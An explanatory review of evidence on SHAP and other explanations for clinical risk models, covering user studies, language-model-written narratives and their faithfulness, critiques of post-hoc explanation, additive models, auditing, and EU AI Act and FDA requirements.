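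Other studies have had better results. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis* reports that dermatologists' balanced accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher with a system that explained its predictions than with one that didn't. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of melanomas they identified and the share of other lesions they correctly ruled out. In an earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, explanations also increased dermatologists' confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the system.

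The explanations in the earlier melanoma study combined written reasons with highlighted regions, so they gave dermatologists more to check than a heatmap would. A SHAP bar chart has no equivalent of those written reasons. The study's results are therefore good evidence that explanations can help, but weaker evidence that SHAP does.

*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* tested the diagnosis of genetic conditions from photographs of faces. One group saw the model's predictions and probabilities, and the other also saw heatmaps and a relevance score for each region of the face. Participants found the support useful, especially when it matched their own reasoning, but it had little effect on their overall diagnostic performance.

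An August 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* compared correct and incorrect AI advice. Primary care doctors and members of the public diagnosed skin lesions using an AI prediction, according to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026). Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw a language model's written explanation or pictures of similar conditions.

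When the AI was wrong, the public's accuracy fell by 21.1% with a written explanation and by 14.6% with the prediction alone. When the AI was right, the written explanation improved their accuracy by 13.4%, more than either of the other formats. Written explanations made people follow the AI more in both cases, as in the invented example of 100 patients.

Doctors were harder to mislead. Their accuracy improved by 17.7% with the written explanations and 25.8% with the prediction alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The explanations made doctors' confidence a better guide to whether they were right. This could help even without a gain in accuracy, because a doctor who knows when to be unsure can order another test or ask a colleague. In the fraud study, the researchers instead tested whether confidence rose, which is an improvement only if people were too unsure before.

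The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* gives a more favourable overall picture. It includes 34 studies that explicitly assessed the effect on decision-making, of which 23 found a positive effect, six found mixed effects, one found a negative effect and four found no effect.

A count of positive studies doesn't show how large the benefits were, or whether they came from the explanation or the prediction. Only six studies in the same review explicitly assessed safety. Two reported positive results, two negative, one mixed and one no effect.

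### Trials in live care

None of the experiments described here isolated SHAP's effect in the care of real patients. Wysocki and colleagues used invented patients, and the fraud study put the explanations in a test version of a working review system.

Some trials have tested medical AI in live care. *Artificial intelligence and its clinical application in Anesthesiology* describes a randomized trial of a system that warns of low blood pressure during surgery. The median time with low blood pressure was 8.0 minutes per patient with the system and 32.7 minutes with standard care. But the trial compared the system only with standard care, so it can't show what an explanation would add to a warning.

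*Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (Wang, Song and Wang, 2026) reviewed research up to March 2026 and found that SHAP was the dominant explanation method in the field. It lists the lack of evidence from prospective trials, which follow patients forward from the start of the study, among the field's critical gaps. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* calls for prospective studies that compare a prediction alone, a prediction with an explanation, and a prediction with both an explanation and a statement of uncertainty. It also recommends recording how often clinicians overrule the model.

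A trial that measured how often doctors caught a model's errors would have to be large, because a good model makes few of them. Suppose a model is wrong for one patient in ten, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in the share of errors that doctors catch. Each group would need about 385 wrong predictions, and so about 3,850 patients. The trial would need even more patients if each doctor treated many of them, because one doctor's decisions tend to be alike.

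## Do written explanations tied to medical knowledge do better?

A narrative explanation is a written account of a prediction. A language model usually writes it from the SHAP scores and the patient's data. The account can include the normal ranges, syndromes and next steps that a waterfall plot leaves out. NEURON, the heart failure system of Chandrasekaran and colleagues, is an ambitious example.

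### How NEURON writes an explanation

NEURON works in six steps:

1. The risk model takes in 18 clinical features from a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care.
2. It also takes in the patient's diagnoses as concepts from the SNOMED CT vocabulary, which files each concept under broader ones. An algorithm turns each concept's place in this hierarchy into 32 numbers, and the software combines these into one set per patient. It also counts the concepts in each broad category.
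3. SHAP scores every input. The software ranks the inputs and labels each one as raising or lowering the risk.
4. The software compares the 18 features with danger thresholds from the medical literature, such as a breathing rate of 30 or more per minute.
5. It looks up the patient's clinical notes and the text of the relevant SNOMED CT concepts.
6. A language model receives all this material and writes a paragraph that interprets it, followed by suggestions for care.

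The suggestions in the published example are to monitor the kidneys and fluid balance more closely and to give more breathing support. These are sensible, but they don't follow from a SHAP score.

The SNOMED CT features made the predictions somewhat better. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried four types of model, and the AUC of the best one, XGBoost, rose from 0.73 to 0.77. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived. But the share of deaths that XGBoost correctly flagged fell from 20% to 18%.

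About half of the rise in AUC came from the 32 numbers, which have no clinical meaning on their own, so NEURON merges their SHAP scores into a single item. The features named in the narratives accounted for 94% of the total size of the scores, but the researchers left the merged item out of that calculation. A doctor would learn almost nothing about the part of the prediction that came from the 32 numbers.

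### What the ratings compared

Chandrasekaran and colleagues turned the SHAP scores into plain text and had a second language model rate this text and the narrative from 0 to 1.

| Rating | SHAP text | Narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to the model | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Medical plausibility | 0.707 | 0.852 |
| Usefulness | 0.502 | 0.823 |
| Sensemaking | 0.270 | 0.793 |
| Average | 0.558 | 0.807 |

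Usefulness and sensemaking account for about 85% of the gap between the two texts' average scores, while their faithfulness scores are almost the same. The researchers define sensemaking partly as "constructing an interpretive narrative", so a list of scores was bound to do badly on it.

The narrative also drew on the patient's notes, the thresholds and SNOMED CT, none of which was in the SHAP text. Its higher ratings may be due only to this extra information. A fairer test would put the same notes and thresholds next to a SHAP chart.

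The averages cover 30 runs on the same patient data, so the study seems to have rated explanations of a single hospital stay. The margins of error therefore show how much the ratings vary between runs, not between patients. The language model also received the same SHAP scores every time, so the runs can't show whether the narrative would change if the scores did. No clinicians took part, though Chandrasekaran and colleagues plan to survey clinicians next.

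The prompt told the language model not to mention "SHAP, attribution, coefficients, or internal mechanics". This spares doctors the jargon but makes it hard to tell where each statement in the final paragraph comes from. The example lists high urea, low oxygen and acute respiratory failure together, so a doctor can't tell which of them moved the prediction most. The heartbeat reports in *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* avoid this by listing the main SHAP scores first and putting the interpretation in a separate part.

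In several of NEURON's test runs, the language model gemma3:4b wrote that the patient was receiving dobutamine and dopamine, although the data showed neither drug. Gemma3:4b is a small model that the researchers ran on their own hardware. It is far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so its errors are poor evidence of how often a leading model would make such a mistake. The narratives in the table came from qwen2.5:14b, which is larger and more reliable but still small by current standards. Ordinary software could catch this kind of error by comparing the narrative with the drug record.

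### Reasons the model never used

Errors are harder to catch when an explanation reports the patient's data correctly but adds a medical reason the risk model never used. In *ContextualSHAP*, Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025) had GPT-4o explain a model that predicts liver disease from age, sex and blood tests. One patient had a high level of GGT, a liver enzyme, with a SHAP score of +0.20. GPT-4o gave the level and the score correctly, then added that the high level was "possibly due to alcohol use". The model had no information about alcohol, and the patients in the dataset had hepatitis C, a viral infection.

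An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if a doctor would find it medically sensible. For example, a faithful explanation of the pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective would not be plausible.

| Statement about a patient with asthma | Faithful? | Plausible? |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma lowered the predicted risk. | Yes | No |
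| Asthma raised the predicted risk. | No | Yes |
| Asthma lowered the predicted risk because past patients with asthma received more aggressive care. | First half only | Yes |

The third statement is the most helpful, and it happens to be true. But its reason isn't in the model or the SHAP scores, so a language model would have to get it from somewhere else. An equally fluent reason could be wrong for a different feature or hospital.

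The second statement is the most dangerous because it hides the model's fault. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) found errors of this kind in accounts of credit decisions. In one dataset, having no checking account counted in an applicant's favour, although it sounds like a drawback. Three features like this caused 43% of the errors in that dataset where the account reversed the direction of an effect.

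Across all the datasets, 86% of such errors presented a favourable feature as a reason for an unfavourable decision. Sometimes the language model's prior associations overrode the scores, and sometimes it made up a reason because nothing in the prompt supported the decision. The most expensive models were the most faithful. Better language models should therefore reduce the problem, but a model that associates asthma with danger could still reverse the sign of asthma's score.

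In *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested how closely medically sensible reasons match those behind a model's predictions. They gave a small language model, llama3.2:3b, each patient's data and predicted risk of death, but no SHAP scores. They then compared the reasons it gave with the three features that had the largest SHAP scores.

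Their measure divides the number of features on both lists by the number on either list. Two lists of three features with one in common score 1/5, or 0.2. The average score for 14 patients was 0.171, and for half of them the lists had nothing in common.

Zhu and colleagues also split the task into four steps: interpreting the data, applying guidelines, considering possible diagnoses and writing the explanation.

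| | Single prompt | Four steps |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with top SHAP features | 0.171 | 0.077 |
| Use of guidelines | 0.143 | 0.762 |
| Medical plausibility | 0.671 | 0.700 |
| Direction matched the predicted risk | 13 of 14 | 11 of 14 |

The four-step version used guidelines far more, but the reasons it gave were no closer to what the risk model had relied on. With only 14 patients, the drop in overlap could be due to chance. A stronger language model would have more medical knowledge, but without the SHAP scores, its account of which features the risk model had relied on would still be a guess. NEURON supplies the scores, so this result doesn't apply to it directly, but the result does show that tying an explanation to guidelines doesn't make it faithful to the risk model.

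### Checking a narrative

Researchers can check a narrative against the SHAP scores by breaking it into separate claims. In *How good is my story?* (2024), a language model reads the narrative and extracts how it ranks the features and whether it presents each one as raising or lowering the prediction. Software then compares these claims with the SHAP table. This method found errors in every narrative that the researchers generated from deliberately scrambled tables. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) also checks the patient's values and sends corrections back for the language model to rewrite the text.

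For the patient whose urea scored +12 and urine output +8, a narrative would fail on rank if it called low urine output the main reason, and on sign if it called the low output reassuring. But GPT-4o's remark about alcohol would pass, because the GGT level and the sign and rank of its score were all correct.

*How good is my story?* therefore also extracts the narrative's assumptions, meaning its claims about why a feature mattered. It explores checking them by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. This could catch a bizarre claim, but probably not the remark about alcohol, which is a well-known cause of high GGT. Perplexity is closer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness. A stricter rule would be to delete any added reason the software can't trace to the patient's record.

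A narrative can match the SHAP scores and still mislead, because SHAP's limits carry over into the text. If interventional SHAP gives creatinine a score of zero, the doctor may read that creatinine doesn't matter. To check a narrative against the model itself, researchers have to vary the features mentioned in the text and see how the prediction changes.

Plausibility needs a different test. Clinicians can rate the text, or software can compare it with medical rules. Chandrasekaran and colleagues used software, scoring 1 for agreement with their rules, 0.6 for partial agreement, 0.5 for a neutral mention and 0 for a contradiction. NEURON's narratives averaged 0.683, lower than the plausibility score of 0.852 from the language model.

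Staying faithful to the model can conflict with matching medical knowledge. SHAP could give a diastolic blood pressure of 48 a risk-lowering score, although NEURON's table counts it as dangerously low. A narrative that reports this score accurately will sound medically wrong, but saying that the low pressure raised the predicted risk would misreport the model. *Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns* describes a system that takes its risk ranges from the prediction model instead of the medical literature. That should make such conflicts rarer, but readers then can't use the ranges to see where the model departs from medical knowledge.

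### Language models as judges

*Enhancing large language model clinical support information with machine learning risk* (Yeh, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether SHAP scores improve a language model's reports. GPT-4o wrote reports on 120 intensive care admissions, using three kinds of prompt and three amounts of information. Another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, graded the reports' clinical quality from 0 to 100.

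| Prompt | Patient data only | With predicted risk | With risk and SHAP scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 68.4 | 68.8 | 69.8 |
| Detailed | 72.3 | 73.1 | 77.6 |
| Five-turn conversation | 88.6 | 89.6 | 89.8 |

Adding the SHAP scores to the best prompt raised the average grade by only 0.2 points, while switching from the simplest prompt to the best one raised it by about 20. GPT-4o could therefore get a high grade without any information about how the risk model reached its prediction, so a high grade for clinical quality is not evidence that a report explains the prediction.

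Claude's grades were close to clinicians' grades. In a separate set of 90 reports, each graded by three clinicians, agreement between Claude's average grades and theirs was 0.979, where 1 is perfect. But these reports came from the same three kinds of prompt, which differed greatly in quality, so a judge that could only tell the three kinds apart would already agree fairly well with the clinicians. Agreement on individual sections was somewhat lower but still good.

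These results support using a language model to grade clinical quality, but not to judge faithfulness, which requires comparing the text with the scores. NEURON's judge was also a different, smaller model, gpt-oss:20b, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues did not compare its ratings with clinicians'.

### What clinicians thought of the text

Lee and colleagues (2025) asked clinicians to assess text from their system, which puts SHAP scores into words for intensive care. According to Chandrasekaran and colleagues, the clinicians rated the text positively for helpfulness and usefulness. The system did not draw on guidelines or a medical vocabulary, so clinicians may welcome clear wording even without them.

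In *CHiRPE*, Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared several explanation formats. Their system uses interview transcripts to identify young people at high risk of psychosis. An ordinary SHAP plot scores single words, which mean little out of context. CHiRPE instead divides the interview into 15 symptom areas, such as ideas of guilt, and averages the word scores in each area. It also picks out the sentence with the highest average score. A language model then writes a short narrative from the surrounding text and adds a quotation from the interview.

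Twenty-eight clinical experts, including psychiatrists and psychologists, rated how easy each format was to interpret.

| Format | Average rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|
| Plot of word scores | 2.18 |
| Transcript coloured by score | 2.50 |
| Plot of symptom scores | 3.71 |
| Highest-scoring sentence | 4.25 |
| Narrative | 4.08 |
| Symptom plot and narrative | 4.32 |

Scoring symptoms instead of words raised the rating by 1.5 points before anyone added a narrative. The highest-scoring sentence also did slightly better than the narrative, and the risk model used that sentence, whereas the narrative includes neighbouring sentences that may have had little effect on the prediction. Even the highest-scoring sentence is not in the patient's own words, though, because a language model summarized the interview before the risk model processed it.

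Dividing the interview by symptom and summarizing it also improved the predictions. In one version of the model, the share of healthy people it correctly identified rose from 40% to 81%, while the share of high-risk people it caught fell from 96% to 93%. Building medical categories into a model can therefore help with both accuracy and explanation. But clinicians had helped design the new formats, and the ten-minute questionnaire asked for opinions without testing understanding.

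Doctors may gain less from added text than other readers. Dwiyanti and colleagues showed their liver explanations to five laypeople and two doctors. The laypeople's average rating for understandability rose from 1.55 out of 5 for SHAP charts alone to 3.28 with text that explained the features and the context. The doctors' average rose from 3.25 to 4.2, but they said they could already interpret the charts and wanted any text to be short. With only two doctors, this is very weak evidence.

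In *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025), a senior endocrinologist judged patients' risk from their notes, then read a language model's explanations and judged again. The explanations never changed the doctor's judgment. Some sounded plausible but gave too much weight to weak or irrelevant signs. The test involved only one specialist and a few cases, and a less experienced doctor might have been easier to persuade.

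### Asking follow-up questions

A conversational interface could address the complaint that SHAP plots are static. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that answers questions about a risk model in ordinary language. A language model translates each question into commands from a fixed list, such as selecting a group of patients or changing a feature. Software then runs the commands on the risk model and puts the results into prewritten sentences. Because the language model doesn't write the answer, it can't add a medical reason to it.

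In one example, a user asks what would happen to people over 30 if their body mass index rose by 10, a question SHAP scores can't answer. The system runs the model again and reports that the share predicted to have diabetes would rise from 53.2% to 69.9%.

The main danger in this design is that the system may misinterpret a question and give a correct answer to a different one. The best translation model that Slack and colleagues tested translated 77% of the diabetes questions into exactly the intended command. Newer language models would probably do better, and the system could show users how it interpreted their question so they can spot mistakes.

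Slack and colleagues had 45 healthcare workers answer questions about a diabetes model with TalkToModel and with a standard dashboard of charts.

| | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| Correct, of those answered | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| Correct, of all questions | 49% | 79% |

This is a large improvement, and it was measured with a real test, which most studies of narratives lack. But the questions covered facts that both systems could display, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular person. Almost half of the healthcare workers' mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions that took several steps to answer. The study therefore shows that TalkToModel makes facts about a model easier to find, but not whether users interpret them correctly. Someone who learns that lower glucose would reduce the predicted risk could still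 mistake this for the effect of a treatment.

Easier conversation may also encourage overreliance. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, found that people understood an AI system better and trusted it more with a conversational interface than with a dashboard. Both groups relied on the system too much, and conversations powered by a large language model made this worse. The researchers suspect that both interfaces led people to overestimate how well they understood the system. In the TalkToModel study, 78% of the healthcare workers said they were more confident in their answers than with the dashboard, but their tasks did not include deciding whether to follow a prediction.

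## Should clinical risk models explain individual predictions at all?

Written explanations and chat interfaces are meant to improve on the SHAP plot, but some critics think hospitals shouldn't rely on post-hoc explanations of single predictions in any format.

The best-known critics of individual explanations in medicine are Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), they argue that current methods can't justify a decision about one patient and call for relying on rigorous validation instead. In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin had proposed that developers build models people can understand directly when the decisions are high-stakes. Defenders of post-hoc explanations say these explanations help clinicians spot implausible predictions, take responsibility for their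 decisions and talk to patients.

### Validation instead of explanation

Ghassemi and colleagues distinguish explaining a prediction from justifying it. As Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) summarize the argument in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, knowing how a model arrived at an output doesn't show that anyone should believe it.

Validation tests the prediction directly. If a hospital finds that about 300 of 1,000 patients with a predicted risk of death near 30% died, a doctor has good reason to take the next prediction of 30% seriously, whatever the SHAP plot shows.

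Other critics say explanations can do harm by making people feel they understand the model. According to HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, Babic and colleagues called this "ersatz understanding" in a 2021 article in *Science*.

*Explainable AI does not provide the explanations end-users are asking for* (2023) compares risk models with drugs. Nobody knows how some accepted drugs work, but patients take them because trials have shown they are safe and effective, and monitoring continues after approval. On this view, a well-validated model needs no explanation either.

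The pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective would pass validation on more records from the same hospital, because the patients with asthma in those records had also received more aggressive care. The harm would begin only when the hospital used the predictions to send such patients to an ordinary ward. A trial of the model in live care could detect this, but only by exposing patients to the danger. A developer who looked at how the model treated asthma could catch the error before such a trial.

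The asthma case supports Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2022), who argue in *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* that clinical validation alone can't prevent a loss of control over AI. *Explainable AI* (2024) similarly replies that explanations aren't meant to replace validation, and that building trust requires both. But the case only shows that someone should inspect the model before a hospital uses it, not that every doctor needs a plot for every patient.

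### Models that people can read

Rudin objects that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it were completely faithful, she writes, "the explanation would equal the original model", and nobody would need the original.

The argument fits LIME, which replaces the model with a simpler one for cases similar to the patient's. It fits SHAP less well because SHAP scores are calculated from the model's own outputs, not from a simplified copy. The problem with SHAP scores is that they leave out a lot, such as what the model would predict if the patient's potassium were lower.

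Hatherley and colleagues reply that simplified accounts can still be useful. They quote the philosopher Andrés Páez, who points out that scientists learn from idealized models that are literally false. But a physicist who ignores air resistance knows what the calculation omits. A doctor looking at a SHAP plot can't tell whether the model contains strong interactions, and so doesn't know how much the plot omits.

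Rudin's condition does hold for additive models. An additive model's SHAP values are its own terms, so the explanation is the same as the model and SHAP adds little.

A generalized additive model is an additive model that gives each numerical feature a curve instead of a straight line. The model reads a value off each curve, adds the values to a constant, and converts the total from log-odds to a percentage. Part of an invented curve for potassium might look like this:

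| Potassium (mmol/L) | Added to the log-odds |
|---|---|
| 2.8 | +0.7 |
| 3.5 | +0.1 |
| 4.2 | −0.1 |
| 5.0 | 0 |
| 6.2 | +0.9 |

Suppose the constant is −3.0, and a patient gets +0.4 for age, +0.8 for urea and +0.9 for a potassium of 6.2. The total is −0.9, which corresponds to a predicted risk of 29%. If the potassium were 4.2 instead, the total would be −1.9 and the predicted risk 13%.

A doctor can work this out from the curve without extra software. The curve also shows that both high and low potassium are dangerous, which a single SHAP score of +0.9 would not show. However, the curve describes only the model's response, so treating the patient's potassium might lower the real risk by more or less than 16 percentage points.

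Developers can add terms for pairs of features, which appear as coloured grids instead of curves. A model with 18 features has 153 possible pairs, so a readable model can include only a few. These terms also bring back some of SHAP's difficulties, because the effect of one feature in a pair depends on the other.

### The price in accuracy

Critics of Rudin's proposal say readable models predict less well. Babic and colleagues describe the black box as typically the most accurate option. Günther and colleagues say it is unrealistic to expect a model to be additive in practice.

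Rudin disputes that the loss of accuracy is inevitable, and some clinical results support her. In Caruana's 2015 pneumonia study, an additive model that included some interactions between pairs of features was about as accurate as boosted trees. Salih and colleagues also found similar accuracy for logistic regression and boosted trees in their heart attack data, which covered only 1,500 people.

These results don't guarantee that an additive model will do as well elsewhere, but a hospital's developers can train both kinds of model on the same records and measure the difference. Suppose the AUC is 0.77 for boosted trees and 0.76 for the additive model. If each patient who died is paired with one who survived, the boosted trees correctly rank one more pair in every 100. Many hospitals might give that up for curves their doctors can check, but a gap of 0.10 would be much harder to accept.

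The loss can be large when the readable model is very simple. In *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules*, Lotfian Delouee, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to summarize each patient as 16 to 128 numbers. They then used small decision trees to find rules in those numbers, such as "if the third number is above 0.52, predict severe disease". No doctor could use such a rule, so the researchers identified the measurements behind it and trained another small tree on those measurements.

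They scored each rule by averaging its sensitivity and specificity, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Dataset | Rule from the original measurements | Rule from the network's numbers | Rule translated back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0.675 | 0.985 | 0.717 |
| Diabetes (Pima) | 0.623 | 0.610 | 0.779 |
| Hospital readmission | 0.537 | 0.526 | 0.753 |

The translated rules beat ordinary rules in five of the six datasets. In the heart disease data, though, most of the advantage disappeared when Lotfian Delouee and colleagues reduced the rule to two conditions on ordinary measurements. That test set had only about 61 people, so the exact loss is uncertain. The scores are also for single rules, so they are a poor guide to how a complete additive model would compare with boosted trees.

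Additive curves are practical only when the features mean something to a doctor, so they work for urea but not for individual pixels of a scan.

### Which complaints remain

An additive model avoids several of SHAP's problems. Its curves don't depend on the order in which software reveals the features, and their shape doesn't depend on the choice of reference patients.

Correlated features are still a problem. Suppose urea and creatinine are perfectly correlated, as in the earlier example, and together they add 0.8 to a patient's log-odds. The model could give urea +0.8 and creatinine 0, or each +0.4, or urea +1.4 and creatinine −0.6. All three versions make the same predictions for real patients, but the last would wrongly suggest that high creatinine is protective. Developers can avoid this by dropping one of the tests.

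The asthma error would also remain. In the invented example, where 5% of patients with asthma died and 10% of the others, the model would learn a term of about −0.75 for asthma. But this term is the same for every patient, so a doctor reviewing the model has to find it only once. Developers can also change it without retraining the whole model. To give patients with asthma a risk of 20% when the others have 10%, they would replace −0.75 with about +0.81. They would have to get the 20% from outside the data, because no patient with asthma stayed on the ward.

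The curves also don't add normal ranges, diagnoses or a patient's earlier test results. A curve for norepinephrine use can't separate the drug's effect from the severity of the illness. Ghassemi's objection applies here too, because seeing directly how a model reached a prediction doesn't make the prediction true. Hatherley and colleagues note that this is a limit of explanations in general.

People can overlook faults in a readable model, too, as Kaur and colleagues found with data scientists.

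### The defence at the bedside

Hatherley and colleagues think critics hold post-hoc explanations to an unfair standard. Human experts often give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgement, and their explanations can be biased and encourage overconfidence, yet doctors still rely on them. But a colleague, unlike a SHAP plot, can answer a doctor's questions and examine the patient.

The best evidence that defenders of individual explanations have for clinical benefit is a 2024 study by Senoner and others. Radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when the AI system highlighted regions of the X-ray than when they used the black-box system. They were also more likely to follow correct predictions and overrule wrong ones, which is what defenders hope explanations will achieve.

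It is uncertain whether SHAP would have the same effect. A highlighted region shows a radiologist where to look and judge whether there is a lesion, whereas a red bar for urea directs a doctor to a number already in the record. Experiments with wrong advice have shown that overreliance also remains a risk.

SHAP is most useful at the bedside when one of the inputs is wrong. Damaged red cells in a blood sample, for example, can make potassium look dangerously high. If potassium has the largest bar in the SHAP plot, the doctor has a reason to repeat the test before acting on the prediction. A plain list of inputs would show the same potassium value, but not that it affected the prediction. Doctors can usually find the largest bar, and this use only requires that they also doubt the value.

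The argument about responsibility is weaker. Hatherley and colleagues accept that an explanation may not justify the model's output, but say it can give clinicians evidence to justify their own decisions. They also discuss a manager who cites a lack of budget for rejecting an upgrade but is really worried about losing influence. The lack of money may be a good justification, but it is a poor guide to what the manager would do if money became available. A doctor who cites high urea as the reason for the model's prediction could mislead colleagues in the same way if a normal urea would barely change the output.

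To strengthen the justification, Hatherley and colleagues recommend combining post-hoc explanations with "institutional explanations", which cover who designed the system, how the designers tried to prevent bias and how they worked with users. Clinicians would also learn how reliable the system is and where it is known to fail. This is close to Ghassemi's position, because much of the justification would come from validation. *Data over dialogue* (2025) makes a related criticism, that work on explainable medical AI has neglected justification.

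Defenders also say that doctors who can predict how a model responds to changes in its inputs can better explain its advice to patients. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations improved such predictions. But the evidence on SHAP from Bilodeau and colleagues is discouraging, and rerunning the model with changed inputs is more reliable. A patient who asks "why am I at risk?" probably wants to know about the illness. The doctor can answer that from medical knowledge and say separately what information the model used and how accurate it has been.

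Hatherley and colleagues suggest limiting overreliance by having software require doctors to record their own judgement before seeing its advice, or to wait 30 seconds for it. Participants in Wysocki and colleagues' study often decided in less than a minute, so a 30-second wait would be a long delay on a busy ward. Clinicians may also want fewer explanations once they know a tool well.

### Uses for developers and auditors

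Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, ask what an explanation must enable a clinician, patient or healthcare organization to understand and do. Asking this separately for each audience resolves part of the disagreement. *Explainable AI does not provide the explanations end-users are asking for* accepts explanations for developing and monitoring models, and objects mainly to giving them to end-users. Ghassemi and colleagues likewise focus on decisions about individual patients. Rudin's objection also applies to developers, because a developer who needs SHAP to find errors has already chosen a model that nobody can interpret.

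Developers can treat a surprising score as a lead to investigate, because they have the model, the training data and time to run further tests. A doctor on a ward usually lacks all three. Cho and colleagues used SHAP this way when they found discharge terms in their notes.

SHAP can also help detect data errors after a hospital starts using a model. Suppose a laboratory switches its creatinine results from mg/dL to µmol/L, so that a result of 1.0 becomes 88. The SHAP values for creatinine would probably change sharply on the first day, whereas checking predictions of 30-day mortality against actual outcomes would take a month. A simple alarm for unusual inputs would also catch this error, but SHAP would show whether it was affecting the predictions.

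A SHAP plot that shows nothing suspicious doesn't prove that a model is sound. Hatherley and colleagues cite work by Adebayo and others, which found that explanations may not reveal a false pattern a model has learned if nobody already suspects it.

Auditors have to be more careful because the company that supplies the plots may want to pass the audit, and a dishonest developer can fool KernelSHAP. An auditor should therefore have access to the model and choose the SHAP version and reference patients independently of the company.

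Even an accurate SHAP plot may not reveal unfairness. Suppose a model ignores sex and predicts a 10% risk of death for a group of men and a similar group of women, but 10% of the men and 15% of the women die. Sex gets an interventional SHAP score of zero, although the model underestimates the women's risk by a third. An auditor would find this by comparing predictions with outcomes for each sex, which is a form of validation.

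### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act separates providers, who develop a system or put it on the market under their own name, from deployers, such as the hospitals that use it. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, high-risk systems must be transparent enough for deployers to understand the results and act on them properly. The provider must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe any ability the system has to explain its output and give deployers the information they need to interpret it.

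Article 13 doesn't name SHAP or any other method. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, lists explainability techniques as one way to help meet several of the article's requirements. A SHAP plot could therefore help, but it wouldn't be enough by itself because it contains no information about accuracy or known risks. If doctors routinely misread the plot, it would also be hard to argue that it helps them interpret the output. Günther and colleagues suggest that their explanation cards could help providers comply. European standards bodies are still writing the detailed standards, and a provider that follows them will be presumed to comply once the EU has published references to them.

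Article 13 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, which Annex III of the Act lists.
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they fall under EU product laws listed in Annex I, including the law on medical devices.

Many clinical risk models will fall under the second date if they count as medical devices. Some will be exempt from the high-risk rules altogether because, according to the regulatory consultancy Emergo by UL, self-certified devices in the lowest class are not high-risk under the device route. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

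Article 86 gives patients a separate right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

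This right covers only systems on the Annex III list, so it doesn't apply to a model that is high-risk solely because it is a medical device. The European Commission's examples of listed healthcare systems include software that decides who is eligible for a screening programme and software that prioritizes emergency department patients without assessing them clinically.

The 2026 amendment did not postpone Article 86. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, so the right formally applies already. But the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply until the later dates, so whether patients can use the right before then is open to dispute.

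A SHAP plot alone would not satisfy Article 86, because it explains a prediction and the patient is entitled to an explanation of a decision. Suppose a hospital places someone ninth in the emergency queue because the model gave a low risk and a nurse found nothing alarming. The hospital would have to explain both factors and how much weight the model's output had. The consumer organization BEUC says in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) that such explanations must let people effectively challenge decisions. The plot could help by showing the patient that the model had used a wrong age or an old test result.

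### What the US guidance requires

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision support software as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains which software is exempt. It must meet four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals or patterns such as a continuous heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, laboratory results and guidelines.
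3. It supports a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's recommendations for meeting the fourth criterion are mostly about information other than SHAP values, even though the criterion seems to call for them. The agency recommends a plain-language account of the inputs, the general method, the data behind the model and the results of validation studies. It also recommends that the software point out relevant facts about the patient, including missing or unexpected values. A SHAP plot might help with those patient-specific facts, but it doesn't show a doctor whether the training data included similar patients or how the model performed on them. The guidance is not binding, and companies may meet the criterion in other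 ways.

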